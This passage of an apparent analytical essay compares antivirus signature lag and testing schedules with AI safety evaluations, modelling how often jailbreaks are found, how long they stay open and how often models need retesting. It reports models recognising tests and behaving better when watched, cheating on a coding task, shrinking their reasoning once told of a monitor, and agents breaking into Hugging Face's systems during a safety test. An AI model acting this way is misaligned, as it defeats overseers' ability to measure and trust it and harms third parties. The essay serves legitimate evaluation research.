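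Malware research offers a partial parallel. Some of the Android malware detectors that Kamol and colleagues studied ended up worse with monthly retraining than without it. But the researchers chose when to retrain and kept dated test data, whereas a system that learns from each conversation would have no pauses between updates.

### Models that recognise tests

In December 2026 AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. One difficulty is that models sometimes behave differently when they think someone is watching. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that in one pre-release test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator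 was reading it, and that OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning once they were told about a monitor.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought, so Anthropic used a stricter measure, described in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal state reviews each test conversation, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the model's recognition of the test to a concrete choice it made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of conversations, against 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema objects, the percentage doesn't show whether recognition made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

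*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that gave models a programming task with a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference to Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

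If a model recognises a share *q* of its tests, and misbehaves at a rate *b* when it does and *a* when it doesn't, the measured rate is

*q* × *b* + (1 − *q*) × *a*.

Suppose a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognised 96% of its tests, it would appear to cheat about 8% of the time, but in ordinary work, where it suspected nothing, it would cheat 34% of the time. The 34% figure could be too low, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some of the runs without the added line.

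Models that recognize a test don't always do better on it. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, and the gap was largest for the models that most often misjudged what a test was for. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of the test's purpose shifted its results substantially in opposite directions. This may explain why Fable 5.2 cheated less, since the added line revealed what the benchmark measured.

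The gap between the test and real use is already there on release day, so it is not a result of ageing. Repeating the same test a month later would repeat the error. A more realistic test could reduce it, and the AI Security Institute built a tool for this that imitates a coding agent at work inside an AI company. Models considered whether they were being tested substantially less often with this tool than with Petri, the Anthropic software it extends. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) used simulated research work of this kind to test whether four models would sabotage safety research, and also examined how well the models could tell a test from real use.

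An old result stays as valid as it was, but a test with fixed scenarios becomes less informative with each release if later models recognise those scenarios more readily. The rise to 43% is consistent with this, although the models also differ in other ways.

A model's ability to recognize tests affects some kinds of evidence more than others. If an expert gets a model to give dangerous instructions, the jailbreak has worked whether or not the model suspected a test. Good behavior in simulated tasks is easier to doubt, because the model may have behaved well only because it suspected a test.

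Antivirus researchers had the same problem with malware that could detect an emulator and hide what it did. Tests of antivirus products could also err the other way and make a product look worse than it was. This happened to the product whose first results KAIST's team discarded, much as it did to the six models in OpenAI's safety tests.

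## What the antivirus record can and cannot predict about AI evaluations

Signature lag measures how long a fix takes. Estimating the chance that a system has an unfixed bypass on a given day also requires the rate at which attackers find new bypasses. Antivirus vendors reported how many new viruses they saw each week, but no AI developer has published a comparable rate, so any calculation for AI has to assume one.

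### Counting open bypasses

Suppose attackers find new bypasses at random, at an average rate of λ a day, and each one stays open for an average of *L* days before the developer blocks it. The average number open at once is then

λ*L*.

The same rule applies to a shop. If ten customers an hour come in and each stays half an hour, there are five in the shop on average, however irregularly they arrive.

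The chance that at least one bypass is open requires stronger assumptions. If discoveries are independent of one another and λ stays constant, the chance that nobody finds a bypass in *t* days is exp(−λ*t*). When every repair takes exactly *L* days, the system has no open bypass only if nobody found one in the last *L* days. The chance that at least one is open is therefore

1 − exp(−λ*L*).

This also holds when repair times vary, provided they are independent of one another and of the discoveries. If the developer never repairs anything, the chance that nobody has found a bypass by day *t* is exp(−λ*t*).

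In 2004 a consultant at Kaspersky told Datamation that the company was seeing about 300 new viruses a week, or 1.8 an hour. That year AV-Test measured average lags ranging from 6 hours 51 minutes for the fastest product to 29 hours 45 minutes for the slowest. At that rate of new viruses, the fastest product would have left about 12 undetected at any moment and the slowest about 53. The chance that the fastest product detected every virus at a given moment would have been about five in a million.

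These estimates are probably too low, because AV-Test timed emergency responses to only four worms. With the average lag of 48 days that Oberheide and colleagues later found for McAfee, the same 300 viruses a week would leave about 2,000 undetected at any one time.

For AI, assume that attackers find one bypass of some stated severity every 30 days on average.

| Repair time | Average number open | Chance that at least one is open |
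| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 day | 0.03 | 3% |
| 3 days | 0.1 | 10% |
| 18 days | 0.6 | 45% |
| 30 days | 1 | 63% |
| No repair, 90 days after release | 3 | 95% |

Anthropic took at most eighteen days to block Amazon's bypass of Claude Fable 5. The model was offline during the repair, so the three-day row is a better measure of the public's exposure.

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) describe a hypothetical developer that adds newly discovered jailbreaks to its training data and updates its models every 24 hours. The developer also allows itself a month to correct the whole deployment if the estimated risk starts rising towards its limit. They call the month an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real developer would need.

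The results depend on λ, the rate at which attackers find bypasses, as much as on the repair time. If attackers found a bypass every week, an 18-day repair time would leave at least one open 92% of the time. If they found one every 300 days, the figure would be 6%.

The discovery rate also depends on how many people are searching. If finding a bypass takes *H* hours of skilled work on average, and attackers together put in *W* hours a day, then λ = *W*/*H*. One bypass every 30 days could mean 3,000 hours of work per bypass and 100 hours of searching a day. If the number of attackers tripled, they would find one every ten days even though the safeguards were no weaker. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer keeps testing after release because safeguards can become less effective as the pool of attackers grows.

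Faster repairs don't reduce the chance that somebody finds a bypass. If attackers find one every 30 days on average, there is a 95% chance that they will find at least one within 90 days, whether repairs take an hour or a month. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, model a defender that divides its budget between finding weaknesses early and repairing them after an attack. They similarly find that faster repair can shorten a compromise without making one less likely. A claim that nobody will find a universal jailbreak this quarter therefore depends only on λ, the rate at which attackers find bypasses.

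### When discoveries cluster, share a cause or differ in severity

Attackers probably don't find jailbreaks at a constant rate. Suppose they find an average of three in the 90 days after a release. At a constant rate, there is a 21% chance that they find at least one in the first week. If excitement about the release leads them to find an average of two of the three in that week, the chance is 86%. The chance of at least one discovery within 90 days is 95% in both cases, so a rate estimated from three months of data could be badly wrong about the first few days.

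Discoveries may also come in batches, for example when one researcher publishes five methods together. Five every 150 days still averages one every 30 days, and with an 18-day repair the average number open is still 0.6. But at least one method would be open on only 11% of days instead of 45%, and attackers would have five to choose from on those days.

Over longer periods, λ could fall as developers run out of weaknesses to fix. Majumdar and Chavan prove this for a fixed list of *N* possible attacks. Their proof assumes that each round of testing has at least a chance *ε* of finding any given unfixed attack, that every repair works, and that later updates never undo it. The chance that any attack remains after *t* rounds is then at most

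*N*(1 − *ε*)^*t*.

If there are 1,000 possible attacks and each round has a 5% chance of finding any given one, 231 rounds are enough to be 99% sure of fixing them all. For a million possible attacks, only 369 rounds would be enough.

Real systems violate these assumptions. Antivirus products lost detections they once had, and the Inception jailbreak may have started working on Claude again after Anthropic marked it as resolved. The list of possible attacks also grows when developers let models hold longer conversations or use more tools. Majumdar and Chavan show that when the list keeps growing, a developer can eventually fix each attack even though at least one is open at any given time. Greater capability can also raise λ. Huang and colleagues found that larger models can be more vulnerable to elaborate jailbreaks because they are better at following the instructions.

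A shared cause makes the repair time misleading. Suppose each repair takes *L* days but has only a chance *r* of removing the underlying weakness, and attackers immediately find a new wording when it fails. The weakness then stays open for an average of

*L* / *r*

days. If one repair in three removes the cause, an 18-day repair becomes 54 days of exposure, and the chance that at least one weakness is open rises from 45% to 83%. A company's records could still show an accurate average of 18 days for each reported prompt.

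The average repair time can also understate the chance that a severe bypass is open. Suppose one bypass in ten is severe and takes 90 days to fix, while the rest take ten days, for an average of 18. If severe bypasses appear every 300 days on average, the 18-day figure gives a 6% chance that one is open at a given time, while their own repair time of 90 days gives 26%.

This is a realistic worry because the hardest weaknesses to fix may also be the most serious. One example in Anthropic's draft severity scale is a jailbreak that exploits a fundamental capability of the model. A plain count of open bypasses is also a poor measure of danger under that scale, because if each level is five times as serious as the one below, one CJS-3 jailbreak matters as much as 25 at CJS-1.

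### Where the two kinds of repair differ

An AI developer can update one service, whereas antivirus vendors had to update millions of machines. This difference matters less for AV-Test's figures, because AV-Test measured only the time until a vendor published a working signature, not the time customers took to install it.

Even those figures include the wait for the next scheduled update, which AI developers can avoid. Kaspersky had recently gone from 20 scheduled updates a week to one every three hours. If signatures were finished at random times, that cut the average wait from about four hours to an hour and a half.

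Publishing an update also didn't guarantee that everyone could get it. Andreas Marx, who managed AV-Test, found that an update might not copy to all of a vendor's servers, and that the first version of a signature might not detect the whole threat. An AI developer whose model also runs on other companies' services could have the same problem getting a fix to all of them. Central control therefore reduces *L* for the developer's own service but doesn't guarantee a quick repair everywhere.

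Blocking a prompt can leave the weakness behind it in place. Majumdar and Chavan note that paraphrases may still work after a developer blocks the original. Antivirus signatures had the same problem with edited copies of a virus, but prompts are easier to change. Anybody can reword a prompt, while changing a virus without breaking it takes some programming skill or a packer.

An experiment with AI agents suggests that a first repair can do little to stop an attacker who adapts. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026) set an attacking agent against a defending one on software with undisclosed vulnerabilities. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker still won 115 of them. In one case, a test confirmed that the original attack no longer worked, but the attacker read the patch and succeeded another way.

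The 117 rounds came from continuing sessions, so they are not independent trials. Users of a hosted AI model also can't read its new classifier and can only try prompts against it. The result is a reason not to count a repair as finished just because the original attack fails, but it isn't an estimate of *r* for jailbreaks.

Developers can also make repairs broader by training a filter on imitations of a known jailbreak. Peng and colleagues found that generating more imitations generally improved defences, and improved the retrained filter most. A developer can therefore use computing power to increase *r*, at least for variations that resemble the original jailbreak. An antivirus analyst choosing a byte pattern could do much less to broaden a repair, although IBM's fuzzy signatures had a similar purpose.

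For models that people can download, the antivirus record on repairs is almost irrelevant, because attackers can keep the unrepaired version. The probability that no bypass has been found by time *t* is then exp(−λ*t*), where λ is the rate at which bypasses are found. At one bypass every 30 days, about 12 would be available after a year, and all of them would keep working on that version. This count may understate the problem, since users can remove the model's safeguards themselves instead of searching for a jailbreak.

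Retrospective tests are a closer comparison, but they can't be used to predict how fast AI evaluations lose validity either. Only the malware changed in those tests, whereas someone who downloads a model can alter its safeguards as well as the attack.

### Where jailbreaks differ from viruses

Antivirus vendors dealt with thousands of separate samples, whereas a handful of general jailbreaks can account for most of the danger to an AI model. For example, Piet and colleagues drew 3,000 attacks from 76 templates. It is fairer to compare a jailbreak technique to a virus family and count each reworded prompt as one sample. This makes the numbers for AI small, which is a separate problem.

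A vendor that sees 300 new viruses a week can estimate the discovery rate λ accurately, but a developer that sees three serious jailbreaks in 90 days can't. The 95% confidence interval for the developer's true rate runs from one every 145 days to one every 10 days. A short period with no discoveries can be even less informative. Claude Fable 5 had no reported universal jailbreak in its first three days in public, which would happen 5% of the time even if the public found one a day on average.

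Another difference is that some malware spreads by itself, so a few hours of lag can decide the outcome. eWeek's *Non-Traditional Antivirus* reports that the first antivirus company with a signature for the mail worm Sober.C took ten hours, Symantec took more than a day, and McAfee took a day longer than Symantec.

In a February 2004 exchange on a security mailing list, Larry Seltzer argued that few attacks spread as far and fast as MyDoom, and that vendors usually had protection against the rest by the time users were likely to encounter them. Randal (2004), in *getting rid of outbreaks and spam*, replied that this had been true in the past. Seltzer's argument fits IBM's data from the early 1990s, when viruses took months to spread, better than it fits the worms that followed.

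People can share a jailbreak with everyone in minutes, but it doesn't copy itself. Once it is shared, the harm probably grows with the number of people who use it, rather than doubling every few minutes or hours as it can with a worm. If 100 people a day misuse a published jailbreak, fixing it in one day instead of 18 prevents 94% of the misuse, whereas either fix would come far too late for a worm like Slammer.

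Some misuse is only possible if a bypass keeps working for a long time. Clymer and colleagues define a serious attempt by a novice as more than two weeks of work towards large-scale harm. If repair times average 18 days and follow an exponential distribution, 46% of bypasses would last at least two weeks. If they average one day, fewer than one in a million would. The novice may not need the model throughout, and could switch to another jailbreak when the first stops working. Fast repair could still do more to prevent a long project than to prevent an attack that requires only one answer.

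IBM found in 1995 that fewer than one in ten known viruses had ever caused an incident. If that was still true in 2004, at most about one to five of the 12 to 53 undetected viruses would have mattered to customers. Most jailbreaks may be similarly unimportant, since many work on only one model or produce information that is already public.

Some evidence suggests that ordinary users don't develop increasingly sophisticated jailbreaks. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts were no more complex than ordinary conversations, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. The models' answers became less toxic over the period studied. The paper concludes that defences were improving faster than attacks, and that academic research might be the only source of truly new and complex jailbreaks.

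That conclusion goes further than the measurements. A simple prompt can be effective, as Amazon's was when it asked a model to read some code and fix its flaws. A model that gives less toxic answers also isn't necessarily less willing to help with a cyberattack. And the study came out before AISI introduced its automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, so limits on the jailbreaks people write by hand may no longer constrain attackers.

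The small share of viruses that spread is also a poor guide to risk from AI, because the danger of a jailbreak need not depend on how many people use it. One capable attacker could cause a disaster by using a jailbreak ten times, whereas a virus that infects ten machines is a minor nuisance. Those ten uses would add very little to a count of incidents.

### How long new software lasts before its first vulnerability

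Antivirus data do not include the time from an AI model's release to its first bypass, but researchers have measured a similar interval for ordinary software. In *Familiarity Breeds Contempt*, Clark, Frei and colleagues (2010) studied 700 versions of 38 popular programs, including operating systems, browsers and server software. For each version, they found the release date and the date when someone first publicly disclosed a vulnerability with a practical exploit.

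The median wait for a version's first vulnerability was 110 days, and waits ranged from one day to more than three years. The researchers call this period the honeymoon. In 431 of the 700 versions (62%), it was longer than the wait between the first and second vulnerabilities. The median ratio of the first wait to the second was 1.54, and 1.8 for major releases. The researchers had expected the honeymoon to be short, because the easiest flaws are all still there on release day.

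If people discovered vulnerabilities at a constant rate λ, the first wait would be longer than the second half the time, and the median ratio of the first wait to the second would be 1. If the rate rose by 54% after the first discovery, the median ratio would be 1.54 and the first wait would be longer in 61% of versions, which is very close to what the researchers found. For software, assuming a constant λ therefore underestimates how quickly the second vulnerability follows the first.

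Clark and colleagues attribute the honeymoon mainly to the time attackers need to become familiar with a program. Code carried over from earlier versions gives attackers a head start, and 77% of the first vulnerabilities also affected at least one earlier version. When the first vulnerability was in new code, the honeymoon ratio was almost twice as high. The researchers suggest that the second discovery comes sooner because it may be of the same type as the first, attackers can reuse their tools, and news of the first may attract other attackers.

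The 700 versions provide fewer than 700 independent observations, because one flaw in shared code can be the first vulnerability in several versions. The overall median ratio of 1.54 is also odd, because it should lie between the medians for open-source software (1.23) and closed-source software (1.48). The 21 versions missing from both groups are probably too few to explain the difference. The finding that most versions had a honeymoon doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

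The software study's median of 110 days is far too long as a forecast for minor jailbreaks. With that median and a constant rate of discovery, only about 2% of releases would have a first discovery within three days. Fable 5 had several jailbreaks in that time, including 11 already known ones that worked on the first day. Similarly, about 21% of first vulnerabilities in the software study were already public when the new version came out, and including them reduced the median honeymoon from 110 days to 83.

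Familiarity may explain why AI models have shorter honeymoons. People can attack any chatbot in ordinary language, so they can apply what they learned from the last model to a new one without studying it first. AISI's comparison of two models released six months apart fits this explanation, since only the older one fell to an attack that was already public, but the newer model also had stronger safeguards.

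Severe jailbreaks are harder to compare with software vulnerabilities. The software researchers counted only vulnerabilities that somebody had shown how to exploit, a stricter standard than counting a screenshot of a mildly improper answer as a jailbreak. According to Anthropic, software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. If so, a universal jailbreak might take longer to appear than a software vulnerability, but expert testers have found some universal jailbreaks within hours. If attackers secretly use a flaw before it is disclosed, the honeymoon period after release can also look longer than it was.

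### Which conclusions carry over

Antivirus products and AI safeguards have many similarities and many differences, and counting them would not settle which conclusions apply to both. The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a better test, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) calls the articulation model. It has two conditions:

- **Prior association:** in the familiar case, there must be a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature one wants to predict.
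- **Potential for generalization:** there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference that would break it.

For example, a square has the largest area of any rectangle with a given perimeter, so one might guess that a cube has the largest volume of any box with a given surface area. Bartha would begin with the proof for rectangles, then check whether anything it relies on is missing in three dimensions. Other differences between rectangles and boxes don't matter.

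Bartha (2020) agrees with the philosopher John Norton that no universal formal rule separates good analogies from bad ones, so each conclusion has to be examined separately.

The argument that AI evaluations go out of date as fast as vendors write signatures fails the first condition, because even for antivirus products, signature lag does not determine how long a test result stays true. The argument would therefore fail however similar jailbreaks are to viruses.

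Specific repair times do not meet the second condition, because fixing an AI system involves different steps from those that produced the antivirus figures. A developer fixing a jailbreak may have to retrain a classifier but has no files to distribute. So neither 6 hours 51 minutes nor 48 days is a sound estimate of *L* for AI.

The antivirus record does support a more modest conclusion about repairs, that AI developers will probably fix some bypasses quickly and leave others open for a long time. Antivirus vendors responded fastest to malware that many customers reported, and took far longer over samples that few people sent in. AI developers also depend on reports and give priority to serious ones. The record can't predict what share of bypasses will remain unfixed. This fits the general guideline, listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that an analogy supports a weak conclusion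 better than a strong one.

The antivirus record also supports the conclusion that a defence does worse against new attacks than against those its makers have seen. Vendors built their signatures and heuristics from existing samples, and developers likewise train safety classifiers on existing jailbreaks. JailbreaksOverTime confirms the pattern directly for AI. A high block rate on published jailbreaks, like a near-perfect WildList score, therefore overstates how well a defence handles new attacks. The antivirus record can't predict the size of the drop for AI, which depends on how different the new attacks are and how many false alarms the operator accepts.

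The honeymoon effect suggests a further hypothesis, that the time between a model's first and second serious jailbreaks is shorter than the time between its release and the first. All three proposed reasons could apply to jailbreaks, because attackers can adapt a successful prompt, reuse their automated tools and see when somebody else has succeeded. But an AI developer may retrain its safeguards between the two jailbreaks, and attackers would then have to learn part of the system again. To test the hypothesis, a researcher would need the dates of at least the first two jailbreaks of similar severity for many models, and the date of every change to their safeguards.

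## How often evaluations are repeated and how often they would need to be

Antivirus laboratories repeat their tests on a schedule, with new malware each time, because old results become outdated. AI developers have also begun to set intervals for repeating evaluations, but most of their rules require a new assessment when a model becomes more capable, and few mention newly discovered bypasses.

### Test rounds and dated certificates

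Virus Bulletin tests each product in its VB100 programme every three months. Vendors can join or leave in any month, so it runs a round every month on a published timetable (Virus Bulletin, 2025). Checking the samples, sending vendors their preliminary results and hearing disputes together take about three weeks. A result is therefore about three weeks old when it comes out, and nearly four months old when the next one replaces it.

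A vendor keeps a VB100 certificate only while the tests continue. According to Virus Bulletin's *VB100 for vendors*, a product must detect at least 75% of the malware and wrongly flag at most 0.05% of clean files. It may fail one test if it passes the next. A vendor that pays for a single test gets a published report but no certificate, and a certificate for one edition of a product doesn't cover the others. Under an earlier version of the rules, a certificate also expired 180 days after the last pass.

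The low pass mark helps the certificate stay accurate. A product that detected 97% of malware in one round could lose 20 percentage points and still pass the next, but a much smaller drop would make a claim of 97% detection false.

The intervals for AV-TEST come from AV-TEST's *Certified Security*, and those for AV-Comparatives from AV-Comparatives' *Real-World Protection Test Feb-Mar 2026* (2026).

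| Programme | Testing | Publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VB100 | Every three months for each product | About three weeks after the test starts |
| AV-TEST, Windows | Monthly | Every two months |
| AV-TEST, Android | Every two months | Every two months |
| AV-TEST, Mac | Every three months, or every six before 2020 | Same as testing |
| AV-TEST, smart-home devices | On request, with a certificate valid for 12 months | After the test |
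| AV-Comparatives, live threats | Over four-month periods | June and November, with interim factsheets |

AV-Comparatives tests antivirus products against malicious web addresses that are active when it runs the test. In February and March 2026 it used 200 of them, and the products were online and could update. The laboratory warns that a score of 100% means only that a product blocked everything in the test. A product that misses 1.5% of such threats would still block all 200 about one time in 20.

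All three laboratories test products that vendors keep updating, so a run of good results is evidence that a vendor keeps up with new malware, but little evidence of how long any one version stays effective. The AI equivalent would be to test the live service every few months, including any changes the developer has made to its filters.

### What triggers a new assessment of an AI model

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its public models and some internal ones, as of a date no more than 30 days before publication. Anthropic also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed in public. It has 30 days to publish an analysis for an internal model with significantly greater risks of certain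 kinds.

These rules limit the age of the model description but not the age of the tests behind it. They also don't require a new report when someone reports a jailbreak. Anthropic handles jailbreaks separately, through its bug bounties and the commitments it made after the Fable 5 order.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets both a timetable and event triggers for updating safety reports. Every six months the company decides whether to update the report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due in less than a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. For models covered by EU law, OpenAI also promises to reassess the risks and update the report whenever it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting them no longer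 holds. Its examples of such grounds are further training, riskier uses of the model and a serious incident.

The first exception is a poor fit for safeguards that weaken over time. An unchanged model's capabilities stay the same when attackers improve, so the six-monthly decision could end without an update just when the old result had become misleading. The event trigger could still apply, but only if somebody at OpenAI noticed the problem. OpenAI does record the foreseeable conditions under which its case would fail. If a public universal jailbreak were one of those conditions, the case would expire when one appeared.

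Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full capability assessment before the first public release of a new frontier model. After each later round of training, the company checks whether the model has gained meaningful new abilities, and repeats the full assessment if those abilities could undermine the case for accepting the risks. The framework sets no fixed interval for these assessments. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below the dangerous level so that a model should trigger an alert before reaching that level, and the company may test more often if progress is narrowing the margin. A new jailbreak would not trigger a capability assessment, because it does not add to the model's abilities.

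The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to describing the problem of ageing. Companies that sign it must review their safety framework every 12 months after a model's release, or sooner if they have reason to think it inadequate. One listed reason is that safeguards have become, or are likely to become, "materially less effective". The review covers the company's procedures and may not lead to new tests of a model. The code separately requires lighter tests throughout a model's life, at trigger points that each company chooses and must justify. These can depend on time, computing power, user access or the tools a model can use.

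Signing the Code of Practice is optional, because companies may show compliance with the EU's AI Act in other ways. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce the underlying rules.

In the United States, OpenAI uses the same governance framework to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and has committed to reviewing the framework at least every 12 months. It promises to update a model's report after an event only for models under the EU act. Outside testing before release was still voluntary in July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. The federal order that took Fable 5 offline in June responded to a reported bypass, but it applied to two models and set no general rule about retesting.

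| Rules | Time | Added capability | Other model change | Reported bypass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Risk Report every 3–6 months | Separate analysis | Covered in the next Risk Report | No new report required |
| OpenAI | Decision every 6 months | Yes | If it materially increases risk | If it undermines the safety case |
| Google DeepMind, capability assessments | No fixed interval | Yes | No | No |
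| EU code, framework review | Every 12 months | Yes | If it makes risks unacceptable | If safeguards become materially less effective |

These rules may change soon. Anthropic put five versions of its policy into effect between February and July 2026. In August, OpenAI was rewriting its older Preparedness Framework, which sets out its approach to severe risks beyond what the law requires (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

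### Expiry dates, event triggers and continuous tests

A fixed expiry date works even if nobody has noticed a problem, and outsiders can easily check it by comparing two dates. But the date is arbitrary unless somebody has measured how fast the result loses validity, and a six-month limit stays the same whether or not a universal jailbreak becomes public during that time. Expiry also needs to have a consequence. An antivirus vendor whose certificate lapses loses the right to advertise it, while an AI developer whose report is out of date can usually keep selling the model.

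Retesting after set events focuses effort on cases where something is known to have changed. New capability and further training are good triggers because the developer always knows about them. The discovery of a bypass is a worse trigger because attackers can keep a jailbreak secret, in which case no retest happens. Someone also has to decide which changes are big enough to require a retest. The fragile models that Bakman and colleagues built lost their safety training after one small, harmless update, which probably would not have required a retest under a rule about "material" changes.

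Continuous testing shortens the time a problem can go unnoticed, but only if the tests can find that problem. AV-Comparatives has a steady supply of live threats because criminals have to put malicious pages where victims will visit them. Jailbreaks are not public unless somebody posts them, so a developer has to look for them by searching its own traffic, running a bounty programme or inventing new attacks. Rerunning the same stored prompts every day does not test for new jailbreaks.

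Antivirus testers also had to give up some realism to run more tests. Virus Bulletin's *VB100 FAQs* explain that imitating an infection more realistically takes more resources per case, so a laboratory can run fewer cases. VB100 tests only file scanning, which is less realistic but allows a far larger test. For AI, automated tests can run daily on thousands of prompts, while searching for a new universal jailbreak takes an expert hours or days.

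### How short the interval would have to be

The formula for the chance of an open bypass also gives a retest interval. λ now counts only bypasses that the developer doesn't know about, and *T*, the number of days between retests, replaces the repair time. If each retest finds every such bypass and the developer fixes them at once, the chance that an unnoticed one exists just before the next retest is 1 − exp(−λ*T*). To keep that chance below a chosen level *c*, the interval can be no longer than

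*T* = −ln(1 − *c*) / λ.

The rates in the table are illustrations.

| Unnoticed bypasses appear, on average | Interval for 5% | Interval for 10% | Interval for 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every 7 days | 9 hours | 18 hours | 5 days |
| Every 30 days | 1.5 days | 3 days | 21 days |
| Every 300 days | 15 days | 32 days | 208 days |

If evaluations are six months apart, the chance of such a bypass being found before the next one stays below 10% only if attackers find one less than once every 4.7 years or so on average. That rate is implausibly low for minor jailbreaks and optimistic even for universal ones, given how quickly expert testers have found them. The six-monthly reports can't replace a continuing search for bypasses, though they were never meant to be the only check.

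Reports from outsiders can help as much as testing far more often. If attackers find a bypass every 30 days on average, and researchers or monitoring promptly alert the developer to nine out of ten, an unnoticed bypass appears about every 300 days. The interval between evaluations that leaves a 10% chance of an unnoticed bypass then rises from three days to 32.

Real tests miss things. If each retest has a chance *s* of finding any given bypass, those it misses carry over, and the average number waiting just before a retest rises from λ*T* to

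λ*T* / *s*.

A test that finds half of the bypasses has to run twice as often for the same protection. This assumes that a second run has a fresh chance of finding what the first one missed. If the test repeats the same attacks, it will keep missing the bypasses those attacks can't detect, however often it runs.

A regular schedule also suits cases where attackers find bypasses at a steady rate. In the earlier example of a rush after release, they find an average of three in 90 days, two of them in the first week. If nobody reported any of them, evaluators would have to retest every nine hours in that week and about every nine days afterwards to keep the chance of a new bypass between tests below 10%.

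The calculation covers only the time before the developer notices a bypass, not the time needed to repair it. With a perfect retest every 90 days, an unreported bypass goes unnoticed for 45 days on average, and an 18-day repair brings the total to 63 days. Cutting the repair to one day reduces the total to 46 days, while retesting every 30 days with the 18-day repair reduces it to 33. More frequent retesting can therefore reduce the time an unreported bypass stays open more than faster repair does.

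The formula understates how useful retesting is because it treats a test only as a way to notice weaknesses that attackers have already found. A good tester may find a weakness first, and each one the developer removes before attackers find it lowers λ.

### Limits on testers' time and access

Experts can't yet retest models every three days. Some outside testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often share one connection to the model with other testers, and the company limits requests, so they soon reach the cap and can't finish a large evaluation. Larger evaluations also use more computing power.

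Good test material is expensive too. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, was asked to build a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, in which models would have to exploit serious unpublished flaws. He said that doing this responsibly would mean competing with the Russian and North Korean governments to buy information about such flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. A test with 20 of them would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it. The test would lose much of its value once the flaws became public, so frequent retesting would mean buying more.

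Lawrence Chan, formerly of the evaluation organisation METR, attributed the short deadlines and limited access to the arrangement being voluntary. Testers who depend on a company's permission have to stay on good terms with it. This matters more after release, because a bad result could then force the company to withdraw a product that customers already use.

Some evaluators would rather spend the available time testing models before release. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, takes a similar position and calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Both proposals have merit, but they would compete with retests after release for the same few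 testers.

### The case against frequent retesting

Shorter intervals between evaluations can make each test worse. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required evaluations every three months. One set finished three days late because the teams were still improving their methods for drawing out the model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) explains that the company extended the interval to six months in 2024 to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. The argument is sound, even though a company has an interest in a looser deadline, because doubling the frequency in the formula gains nothing if it halves *s*.

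Testing can also cause harm. Axios reports that OpenAI's models, acting on their own during a safety test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests of dangerous abilities need secure isolation, and each repeat is another chance for that isolation to fail. Continuous monitoring takes extra computing power, and Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

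More tests produce more false alarms. If each retest has a 5% chance of reporting a serious problem that isn't there, monthly tests produce at least one false alarm in 46% of years, and weekly tests in 93%. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. A second test might show within a day that there was no problem, whereas a suspension like Fable 5's would leave every user without the model for more than two weeks.

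Fixing real findings can also do harm, because each fix may block some legitimate requests. Suppose a developer adds one filter after each monthly test, and each filter wrongly blocks a different 0.05% of harmless requests, the most that VB100 allows for a whole antivirus product. After a year, the filters together would block 0.6% of harmless requests. Users whose legitimate work is repeatedly blocked might move to a model with weaker safeguards.

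Virus Bulletin limits this problem by testing every product on clean files in the same round as the malware. It notes that a test with 100 clean files would almost certainly miss any false alarms, while 100,000 are enough to tell a rate of 1% from one of 0.01%. An AI developer could do the same with harmless requests, which are much easier to collect than new jailbreaks, and publish the share of these requests its safeguards block alongside the share of attacks they miss.
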